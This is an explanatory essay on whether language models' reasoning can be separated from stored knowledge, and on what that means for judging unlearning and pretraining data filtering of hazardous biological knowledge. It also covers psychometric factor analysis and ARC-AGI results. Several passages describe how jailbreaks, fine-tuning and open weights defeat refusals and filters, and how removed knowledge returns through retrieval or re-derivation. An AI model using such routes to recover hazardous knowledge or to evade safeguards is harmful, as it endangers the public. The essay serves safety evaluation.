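# Separating reasoning from stored knowledge in language models, and what it means for hazard evaluation

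## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to continue any text it is given. It absorbs a lot of information in the process, some of which could help someone do serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Developers therefore try to keep hazardous knowledge out of their models or remove it afterwards. How much protection this gives depends on whether knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, so that a model can lose one and keep the other. A model that has lost a fact but still reasons well might look the fact up or work it out again.

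### An author who never existed

The problem appears in a harmless experiment. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The model first learned a set of questions and answers about invented authors, so it could not have learned the facts elsewhere. The researchers then altered it to forget 5 percent of the set.

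One of the forgotten authors was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956. When asked for the full name of the author born there on his birth date, the altered model produced a string of disconnected words beginning "Author Kuwait author author". It answered correctly when the researchers put a sentence stating the name before the question, when they reworded that sentence, and when the passage gave only his given, middle and family names separately, so that the model had to combine them. A second language model graded the answers across all the forgotten material from 0 to 1. The altered model averaged 0.01 from memory and 0.99 when the prompt contained the fact.

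Before getting this result, Peng and colleagues tried six standard methods of making a model forget facts, and all six also damaged its ability to use supplied text. With the ordinary form of RMU, the method behind the Al-Kuwaiti example, the model scored zero whether or not it was given the answer. The researchers fixed this by adding a training term that pulled the model back towards its original answers whenever the question contained the fact. NPO, one of the methods that did less damage without this change, left the same model scoring 0.19 from memory and 0.81 with the text supplied.

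Peng and colleagues count the recovered answers as a success. They have in mind material such as copyrighted chapters or personal records, which a model should not recite from memory but may use when a user supplies it. If the forgotten material is hazardous, the same recovery means the safeguard has failed.

### Where an answer comes from

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it outputs for a given input. Developers set most of them in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage runs for weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples. Shorter rounds of later training, often called fine-tuning, adjust the weights for particular uses. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Its stored knowledge,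 which researchers also call parametric knowledge, is what it can tell a user from its weights, with no outside help.

The prompt is the text given to the model at the time of use. It contains the user's question and can also include instructions from the developer, a document the user has pasted in, or the results of a web search. Fetching outside text and placing it in the prompt is called retrieval, and is usually done by the software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models to a chat interface and web access, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has used. Removing knowledge from a model does not remove it from the web.

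The altered model got al-Kuwaiti's name from the prompt, since its weights no longer supplied it. Researchers call a test closed-book when the model must answer from stored knowledge alone, and open-book when the relevant text is supplied with the question. The model still uses its weights in an open-book test, because without them it could not read the text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. With four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25 percent, so a score near that level suggests the model has nothing useful to draw on. Leading models now score above 90 percent on MMLU, a widely used set of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real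 use. One cause is contamination, where the test questions were already in the training data. A contaminated question may seem to test reasoning when the model only has to remember the answer.

Reasoning here means combining given or remembered information in steps to reach an answer that was not itself given or remembered. Many recent models write out these steps before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace immediately answered "sugar cube" and then forced the clues to fit. A reasoning model went through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Its facts about coffee were stored knowledge,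 but the improvement came from checking several candidates against the clues. A trace does not guarantee good reasoning, though, and models also produce long traces that are repetitive or irrelevant.

### Taking knowledge out

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The idea began in privacy, where a person might ask a company to delete data that its model had already learned from. The cleanest remedy is to train a new model without the data, but for a large model that costs too much to repeat at every request. Most methods therefore adjust the existing weights to worsen the model's answers on a "forget set" while holding its behaviour steady on a "retain set" of everything else. For safety work, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires that the system neither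 show nor keep the chosen knowledge and that its performance on unrelated tasks not suffer.

Data filtering starts earlier, when developers leave chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it directly. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scored every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team dropped the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, the words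 and word fragments that a model reads, so that a document could lose one sensitive passage and keep the rest.

Chen and colleagues chose filtering because existing methods for unlearning harmful content after training can fail to eliminate it and can impair other abilities. But filtering has to happen before training, which is the expensive stage, so a developer who later finds a gap in the filter must train again or rely on another safeguard. Filtering is nonetheless one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's documentation for one such model, in which the company said it had filtered the pre-training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity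 knowledge".

### Why developers do not rely on refusals

The more familiar safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. People have found many ways around it, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and fine-tuning, a little of which can remove the refusals altogether. According to Rathi and Radford, pre-training gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly makes them usable, so a capability that exists in the underlying model is very hard to remove.

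A company that keeps its weights private can also screen the model's inputs and outputs and watch for misuse, though Rathi and Radford note that people have found low-effort jailbreaks for these defences too. A company that releases the weights gives these defences up, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them and remove any outside filter, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, study filtering training data for this reason. They argue that an attacker should have a much harder time extracting hazardous material that the model never learned. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI risk, makes a similar argument on the grounds that protections added after pre-training are often easy to undo.

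Refusals also change from one version of a model to the next. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one of the hazard benchmarks. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) concerns a benchmark of 542 biology prompts, to which even a released model can respond differently on different days.

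### Testing for hazard

A hazard evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm. It has to distinguish what the model can do from what it is willing to do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. This is why SecureBio's testers also had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards.

The easiest kind of hazard evaluation to run is a question benchmark. A public test of dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so benchmark makers ask instead about proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive material that they expect to accompany the hazardous kind. The best-known example is WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that many studies of knowledge removal use. A model that does badly on such a test after filtering or unlearning lacks the proxy knowledge, and evaluators infer that it lacks the hazardous knowledge too.

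Other evaluations test people who are using a model, to measure "uplift", or how much the model improves what a person can do. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory study by the organisation Active Site, in which language models had not made novices more capable. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model today. Studies with people come closer to the real concern than question benchmarks do, but they are slow, and a developer choosing a filter will usually look at benchmark scores first.

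### The argument in four steps

The worry about removal can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Reasoning and stored knowledge are separable in language models.
2. Removal acts on stored knowledge and leaves reasoning largely intact.
3. Strong reasoning, with the help of retrieval or related knowledge, can replace what removal took away.
4. Therefore, a low closed-book score after removal can overstate how safe the model is.

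The conclusion is about what an evaluator learns from a score. Someone could accept it in full and still think removing knowledge is worthwhile, because it raises the effort an attacker needs or works alongside other safeguards. The conclusion is also worded with "can" because a closed-book score might be a good guide for a weak model with no access to outside text.

The third premise covers two routes, retrieval and re-derivation. In retrieval, the simpler route, the missing text comes back through the prompt, as it did for Al-Kuwaiti. In re-derivation, the model infers the missing knowledge from what it has retained or is given. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates re-derivation with animals. Suppose a model has learned six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is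 big and striped, while a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the concept of a tiger is removed perfectly, all of its features remain, because the model needs them for cats and zebras, and a user can restore the concept with a one-line definition. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the same is true of a model that was never trained on tigers, and no unlearning method can do better than never having trained on them. Barez and colleagues go further and argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept.

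How far this works in practice depends on how much knowledge the model lacks. One line is enough to define a tiger for a model that knows about cats and stripes. But a long technical procedure may depend on many details that the model couldn't infer, some of which may not be on any page a search could find.

The second premise can fail in a way that makes the closed-book score accurate. Ordinary RMU left Gemma-2B-IT unable to use the answer even when it was in the prompt, so for that model and that material, a score of zero from memory did not overstate the effect of removal. If every removal method worked like this, the conclusion would be much weaker, but the model would also be less useful to people with good reasons to supply the text.

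The other premises depend on the first. If reasoning well about biology consists largely of knowing a lot of biology, then removing the knowledge also removes the reasoning and leaves little to rebuild from. If a model instead has a general ability to reason that it can apply to any subject, that ability survives the loss of one subject and can be used on it again when the material is available. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction in people, between a fluid ability to solve unfamiliar problems and a crystallized ability that comes from learning, and researchers have begun to look for the same distinction in language models.

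## What fluid and crystallized ability can mean for a language model

### Cattell's two abilities

The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the distinction between fluid and crystallized ability in 1943 and developed it in a 1963 paper. Finding the next figure in a series of abstract shapes requires mostly fluid ability, because prior learning helps little. Crystallized ability covers skills as well as knowledge, and psychologists often measure it with vocabulary tests. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) used the psychologists' letters to show that part of Cattell's idea came from Donald Hebb, who presented two types of intelligence, A and B, at a conference in 1941. Cattell adopted the two types and renamed them.

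Kyllonen writes in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* that fluid ability peaks earlier in life than crystallized ability, yet people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Cattell explained this correlation with the investment hypothesis, which holds that people build crystallized ability by using fluid ability to learn. If two children read the same books, the one who is quicker to see patterns should learn more words.

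There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, describe a 2004 study by Ferrer and McArdle as perhaps the most thorough test of it. Ferrer and McArdle asked whether people invest fluid ability in crystallized abilities, and concluded that "the answer seems to be negative". Kan and colleagues, who defend a version of the hypothesis, replied in 2011 that other things, such as what a person is exposed to at school, may also build crystallized ability.

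Later psychologists fitted both abilities into a larger scheme. John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test results and in 1993 arranged human abilities in three layers. The top layer is general ability. The middle layer has eight broad abilities, including fluid ability, crystallized ability and processing speed. The bottom layer has 70 or more narrow abilities, such as induction and quantitative reasoning, which both belong to fluid ability. The review *Giftedness* notes that Cattell and John Horn had a similar scheme but rejected a single general ability at the top. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) scheme merges the two schemes.

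By Kyllonen's account, critics of CHC complain that it lists too many abilities and plays down the general one. A rival scheme built around verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities fits some data better. But all these schemes rely on a statistical method called factor analysis, and Johnson, one of the rival scheme's designers, has warned that it "spits back at us only what we put into it". Factor analysis infers unobserved abilities from how test scores rise and fall together, so it can find only abilities that the chosen tests measure.

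### Which ability lies closer to general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer a general factor, *g*, from this pattern. They disagree about whether fluid or crystallized ability is more closely related to *g*. In a large study that combined several test batteries, Caemmerer and colleagues (2020) could not statistically distinguish fluid ability from *g*. But among individual tests, vocabulary and general knowledge usually correlate most strongly with *g*, and Kan and colleagues (2013) found that tests which depend more on culture tend to correlate more strongly with it.

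Both findings can be true, as Sarraf and colleagues explain. In a layered scheme, a test's link to *g* is the link between *g* and a broad ability multiplied by the link between that ability and the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fluid ability has a link of 1.0 to *g* and 0.6 to a puzzle test. The puzzle test's link to *g* is then 0.60. If crystallized ability has a link of 0.85 to *g* and 0.8 to a vocabulary test, the vocabulary test's link to *g* is higher, at 0.68. Fluid ability is closer to *g*, but a single puzzle test measures it less well than a vocabulary test measures crystallized ability.

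A large vocabulary, then, is a good sign of general ability in people, but it may be a poor one in a language model. People read a limited amount and differ in how much they learn from it, whereas a developer can train a model on trillions of words. Even if the investment hypothesis were right about people, how much a model knows could depend more on how much text it was trained on than on how well it learns.

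### Three contrasts that come apart

People who apply Cattell's terms to language models often conflate three distinctions. Fluid and crystallized ability differ in how much a solver relies on earlier learning. The distinction between reasoning and factual knowledge is whether the solver works through steps or recalls a fact. The distinction between prompt and weights is which of the two contains the information when the model answers.

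The three agree in easy cases, such as when a model names the capital of Peru by recalling a learned fact from its weights. They disagree in most other cases, including that of the invented author Al-Kuwaiti, whose name a model could give only when the prompt contained it.

| Task | Fluid or crystallized | Reasoning or recall | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital of Peru | Crystallized | Recall | Weights |
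| Giving Al-Kuwaiti's name when the prompt states it | Crystallized (reading is a learned skill) | Neither, mostly copying | Prompt |
| Solving a familiar type of maths problem with new numbers | Mostly crystallized | Reasoning | Method in the weights, numbers in the prompt |
| Choosing a move in a chess position never seen before | Mixed | Reasoning | Rules in the weights, position in the prompt |
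| Translating with a grammar supplied in the prompt | Mixed | Reasoning | Grammar in the prompt, skill in using it in the weights |

A model can reason through a new problem using a memorised method. For example, it may be asked how long two pipes take to fill a tank together if one takes three hours alone and the other takes seven. The model may never have seen these two numbers together, and it has to work through several steps to get the answer, 2.1 hours, so it is reasoning. But textbooks contain thousands of problems about pipes and tanks, and a model that has learned the method only has to put in the new numbers. Similarly, a model can prove a new theorem using a memorised method such as induction, in which one proves a statement for the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next.

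Crystallized ability thus includes procedures as well as facts, and a model can do a lot of reasoning with crystallized skill alone.

The supplied grammar is a harder case. Suppose a prompt describes a language absent from the model's training data, gives "kir" as the word for dog, and states that doubling a noun makes it plural. A model that translates "dogs" as "kirkir" has produced a word that was in neither its weights nor its prompt. The task looks fluid because the language is unfamiliar, but it also requires stored knowledge of nouns and plurals, and the training data may have included doubled plurals from other languages.

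### When a problem counts as unfamiliar

Fluid ability shows in how a model handles unfamiliar problems, so measuring it requires knowing which problems are unfamiliar to that model. This is fairly easy to judge for people but very hard for language models, because their training data are vast and developers mostly do not disclose them. Even a newly written problem may closely resemble one posted on a forum ten years ago.

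Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated how familiar a position is to a model without seeing the training data, by assuming that positions masters have often reached are likely to be in it. They made three sets of 500 positions: familiar, scrambled and random. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the scrambled set, they played ten random moves per side from the start and kept positions that were missing from the database. For the random set, they scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board, producing positions that would almost never arise in a real game. They then asked each model for the strongest move.

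Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2 percent of familiar positions, 8.2 percent of scrambled ones and 51.6 percent of random ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2, 17.0 and 72.0 percent, though these include answers in faulty notation, which Claude gave far more often than Gemini. The rules are the same on every board, so a player who had fully learned them should not break them more often in unusual positions, even if random ones are harder to play well. These models seem to have learned the rules partly as habits that fit ordinary positions.

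Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason more, its moves improved on every kind of board. Its average loss per move fell by 77 percent in familiar positions, to about an eighth of a pawn. In random positions it fell by 65 percent but was still about three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Because the proportional gain was smaller on random boards, the researchers suggest that written reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. That interpretation is open to doubt, because in absolute terms reasoning helped most on the random boards, where memory should help least. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the study does not cover the much stronger models of late 2026.

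Pleiss and colleagues also could not vary familiarity alone, since random boards differ from ordinary ones in their pieces and tactics as well as in familiarity, and they could not confirm which positions were in the training data. Few subjects have anything like a database of master games, so researchers usually have to judge how new a question in biology or law is by looking at it.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

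If nobody can be sure that a given problem is new to a system, one alternative is to measure how quickly the system learns. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system already knew (its priors), how much it had practised (its experience) and how far the tasks differed from that practice. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks they could not have known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

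Under this definition, high skill alone proves little. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have reached the same level through enormous amounts of training data or rules a programmer wrote, which Chollet says let developers "buy" skill. This is why one might doubt that a model's knowledge is evidence of its general ability.

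Chollet also distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which carries out a task. In his example of a neural network that learns a game, the network and its training algorithm together are the intelligent system, and the trained network is the skill program. A language model with fixed weights would then be a skill program that can no longer learn, except that it can still learn something from its prompt, as with the unknown grammar. When it does, the model is the learner and the prompt is its experience.

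*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in learning, as in Chollet's definition. It accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build a test on, and does not present his as the one true definition.

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept out language, learned symbols such as arrows, and anything else people pick up from their culture. The tasks assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It consists of knowing that objects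 hold together and persist, knowing that some things pursue goals, and having a basic sense of number and space.

### What the ARC-AGI tests show in 2026

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent on it, with the help of large amounts of artificial practice data. The best score in the 2026 contest was 91 percent.

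In March 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games. A player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal and has to work out what to do by trying things (ARC Prize, 2026). People could solve all the games, while Chollet (2026) reported that leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with people seeing the game for the first time, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

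The gap closed within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in its best setup in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. By November, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

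These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. Another setup also preserves its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the other, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2 percent.

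The effect was already visible in weaker models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but with these changes Sol solved all six levels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 percent in the official setup to 95 percent with their software. They did not change the model's weights, so the model already had much of the ability in July and the official test had not measured it.

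How fluid the ability is remains open to question. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions but not how long a model thinks between them, so a model can match a person's score with far more computation. Models have also become familiar with the tests. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, in its reasoning on grid puzzles, called cells green and magenta when the prompt contained only numbers. ARC uses those colours, so the model had evidently learned about the format in training, even if it had not seen those particular puzzles.

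In the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 36 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal. That is higher than the winning score on the private puzzles a year earlier. A model that small can store very little of the world knowledge that a large language model does, so some skill at abstract puzzles evidently doesn't require that knowledge. The result doesn't show whether the model could reason about anything other than such puzzles.

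### Are language models mostly crystallized?

Some people who write about AI safety argue that language models have mostly crystallized ability. In their view, training builds skill very well wherever there is plenty of data, which is enough for a surprising range of work, but a model is weak at handling something new compared with a person who is equally skilled in those areas. Models matched humans on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, while remaining mediocre at many other tasks. People had once expected a machine that could do this to be able to do nearly everything else too. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed a striking example in July 2026. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it scored under 8 percent on games that people can work out as they play.

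Those who hold this view treat it as a possibility worth testing, and one that would affect how fast AI progresses if true. They regard fluid and crystallized ability as ends of a continuum, and they do not think that models merely repeat their training data. They also accept that models have been improving in many areas at once, which would be odd if each skill needed its own data.

The strongest reply comes from the results of the following months. The ARC-AGI-3 games were new to the models, and by September a model was solving them in fewer steps than most people. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score also turned out to depend heavily on the test setup. Then in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, so nobody could have memorised the proof. A defender of the crystallized view can still answer that training data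 contains a lot of mathematics and that a new proof may combine known methods. ARC Prize also seems to see a remaining gap, since it plans a fourth test for early 2027 on whether models can come up with new ideas.

Fluid and crystallized ability may be less distinct than they seem, because a way of handling new problems can be learned. Given enough varied practice, a model could learn to try each available action, note what changes, guess a rule and test it. That habit would be crystallized, because it came from training, but it would let the model solve new problems, which psychologists attribute to fluid ability.

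When developers remove knowledge from a model, how general a learned skill is matters more than whether it counts as fluid or crystallized. A model can learn the habit of testing guesses from texts on many subjects, but it learns skills specific to one field, such as judging which fault most likely spoiled a laboratory culture, from the same texts as the field's facts. A filter that removes those texts may well remove both the skills and the facts.

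## How factor analysis finds abilities in test scores

If models learn skills and facts from the same texts, those that score higher on reasoning tests should tend to score higher on knowledge tests too. Factor analysis infers abilities from such patterns. Charles Spearman devised it in the early 1900s for human test scores, and researchers now apply it to language models by treating each model as a test-taker. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes this analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive, since the method needs only a table of scores and does not assume that models think like people.

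### From a table of scores to factors

The table of scores has a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) covers 27 tasks and 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) covers 19 tasks and 4,395 models. The analyst usually puts the benchmarks on a common scale first, so that 0 is the average model's score and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

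The analyst next computes the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that the models' scores have the same order and relative spacing on both benchmarks, and 0 means that a model's score on one does not help predict its score on the other. Nineteen benchmarks make 171 pairs, and the analyst arranges their correlations in a square table called the correlation matrix.

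Factor analysis tries to reproduce this matrix with fewer variables than there are benchmarks. Kearns writes the model as

B = LF + E

- B is the table of scores, and the only part the analyst can observe.
- F has a row for each factor and a column for each model. It records how much of each ability each model has.
- L has a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. Its entries are the loadings, which give the strength with which each factor predicts each benchmark.
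- E is the remainder, meaning anything that affects one benchmark alone, such as an unusual answer format.

Suppose a history test has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor and 0.5 on a knowledge factor. A model that is 1 unit above average in general ability and half a unit below average in knowledge has a predicted score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.55. If it actually scores 0.70, the remaining 0.15 is part of E.

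Because E affects each benchmark separately, any correlation between two benchmarks has to come from the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, you can calculate the correlation by multiplying the two benchmarks' loadings on each factor and adding the products. As dynomight (2021) explains in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, if there is only one factor and you already know a person's position on it, learning that they did well on one test doesn't help you predict how they will do on another.

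### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two reasoning tests and two knowledge tests all load 0.8 on a general factor. The knowledge tests also load 0.5 on a group factor, meaning one that only some of the tests share.

The two reasoning tests share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The same is true of any reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. The two knowledge tests share both factors, so their correlation is 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.89.

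| | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Knowledge 1 | Knowledge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Knowledge 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1 |

An analyst who has only this table can calculate the loadings from the correlations. If we assume for now that one factor explains all the correlations, the correlation between any two of the first three tests is the product of their loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve Reasoning 1 and dividing by the third gives the square of Reasoning 1's loading: 0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64 = 0.64. The loading is therefore 0.8, and the same arithmetic gives 0.8 for the other tests.

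With these loadings, the knowledge tests should correlate at 0.64. They correlate at 0.89, so the analyst adds a group factor to account for the extra 0.25. Two tests are too few to determine their loadings on this factor, because different pairs of loadings, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.55 and 0.455, multiply to about 0.25. Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018), in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*, had two scores for each group factor and had to fix these loadings in advance. If the analyst sets the two loadings equal, each is 0.5, and the analyst has recovered all the original numbers.

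The reasoning tests correlate with each other exactly as strongly as they do with the knowledge tests. Kearns explains that if two mathematics benchmarks correlate no better with each other than with a history quiz, there is no statistical case for a separate mathematical ability. By that standard, the table supports a separate knowledge factor but no separate reasoning factor, even though half the tests are reasoning tests.

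### How many factors to keep

Software will fit as many factors as the data allow, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. Most rules for this use eigenvalues, which measure how much the scores vary along each of several independent directions. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the number of tests. If the tests were unrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1 in a very large sample. An old rule called the Kaiser criterion therefore keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. But in a limited sample, chance alone lifts some eigenvalues above 1, so the rule keeps too many factors.

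John Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real table and computes their eigenvalues. A factor is kept only if its eigenvalue is larger than the one in the same position in the random data. In *Translation, Content Validity, and Psychometric Evaluation of the Personality Inventory for DSM-5*, a study of an Arabic personality questionnaire, the fifth eigenvalue was 1.09. That was high enough for the Kaiser criterion, but the threshold from the random data was 1.33, so parallel analysis kept four factors. The researchers fitted five anyway, because the theory behind the questionnaire has five and a five-factor model fitted acceptably.

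The worked example shows how parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. The eigenvalues of its matrix are 3.05, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.11. In random data the second eigenvalue would be close to 1, so the analyst would keep one factor and miss the knowledge factor. This happens because the eigenvalues include each test's unshared variance. If the analyst subtracts that variance first, the eigenvalues become 2.83, 0.23, 0 and 0. Random data treated in the same way have eigenvalues near zero when the sample is large, so with enough models the analyst would keep the second factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) accordingly matches its parallel analysis to its method of extracting factors.

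*Algorithmic jingle jungle*, a comparison of factor-analysis software, recommends using several criteria together to choose the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which balances a solution's fit against its simplicity. With language models, parallel analysis has supported one factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), up to three in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and five in Kearns's thesis.

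### Rotation

Even when the number of factors is settled, the loadings are not unique. An analyst can blend the factors into new ones and adjust the loadings to compensate, without changing any predicted correlation. With two factors, this is like turning the axes of a graph while the points stay where they are, so statisticians call it rotation. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique rotation lets them correlate. Analysts usually choose a rotation that gives each test a high loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the rest, because such factors are easier to name.

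The matrix in the worked example has at least three tidy solutions. All of them reproduce its correlations exactly.

| Solution | Loadings of reasoning tests | Loadings of knowledge tests | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor and knowledge factor | 0.80 general | 0.80 general, 0.50 knowledge | 0 |
| Reasoning factor and knowledge factor | 0.80 reasoning | 0.94 knowledge | 0.85 |
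| General factor and reasoning factor | 0.68 general, 0.42 reasoning | 0.94 general | 0 |

The first solution suggests a general ability with a store of facts added to it. The second has two distinct but closely related abilities and no general factor. In the third, the general factor is whatever the knowledge tests have in common, and reasoning is added to it. No amount of extra data on the same four tests could show which solution is right.

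Eid and colleagues point out that when one set of tests has no group factor of its own, that set defines the general factor. In the first solution, that set is the two reasoning tests, so someone who calls the factor "general intelligence" is naming what those two tests share. When a study reports a general factor, it therefore helps to check which tests load only on that factor.

### Testing a structure chosen in advance

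In exploratory factor analysis, the software estimates every loading freely and the analyst interprets the result. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst first sets some loadings to zero based on theory, then checks whether the restricted model still fits the data. Burnell and colleagues used exploratory analysis on language models, while Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory analysis, taking their hypotheses from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme of human abilities.

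*The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* (Dunn and McCray, 2020) compares four structures an analyst might test. A one-factor model has a single ability behind every test. A correlated-factors model has several abilities and no general one, like the second solution above. In a higher-order model, tests load on broad abilities, which load on a general factor, as in Carroll's layers. In a bifactor model, every test loads directly on the general factor and may also load on a group factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated.

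The bifactor model seems ideal for separating knowledge from general ability, because it divides the variance of each test into a general part, a group part and error. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* reports that it fit the data better in more than 90 percent of comparisons on batteries of mental tests. This is weaker evidence for the bifactor model than it appears because, as Dunn and McCray explain, the higher-order model is a restricted version of it and so has less freedom to match the data. They advise against choosing a structure by fit alone.

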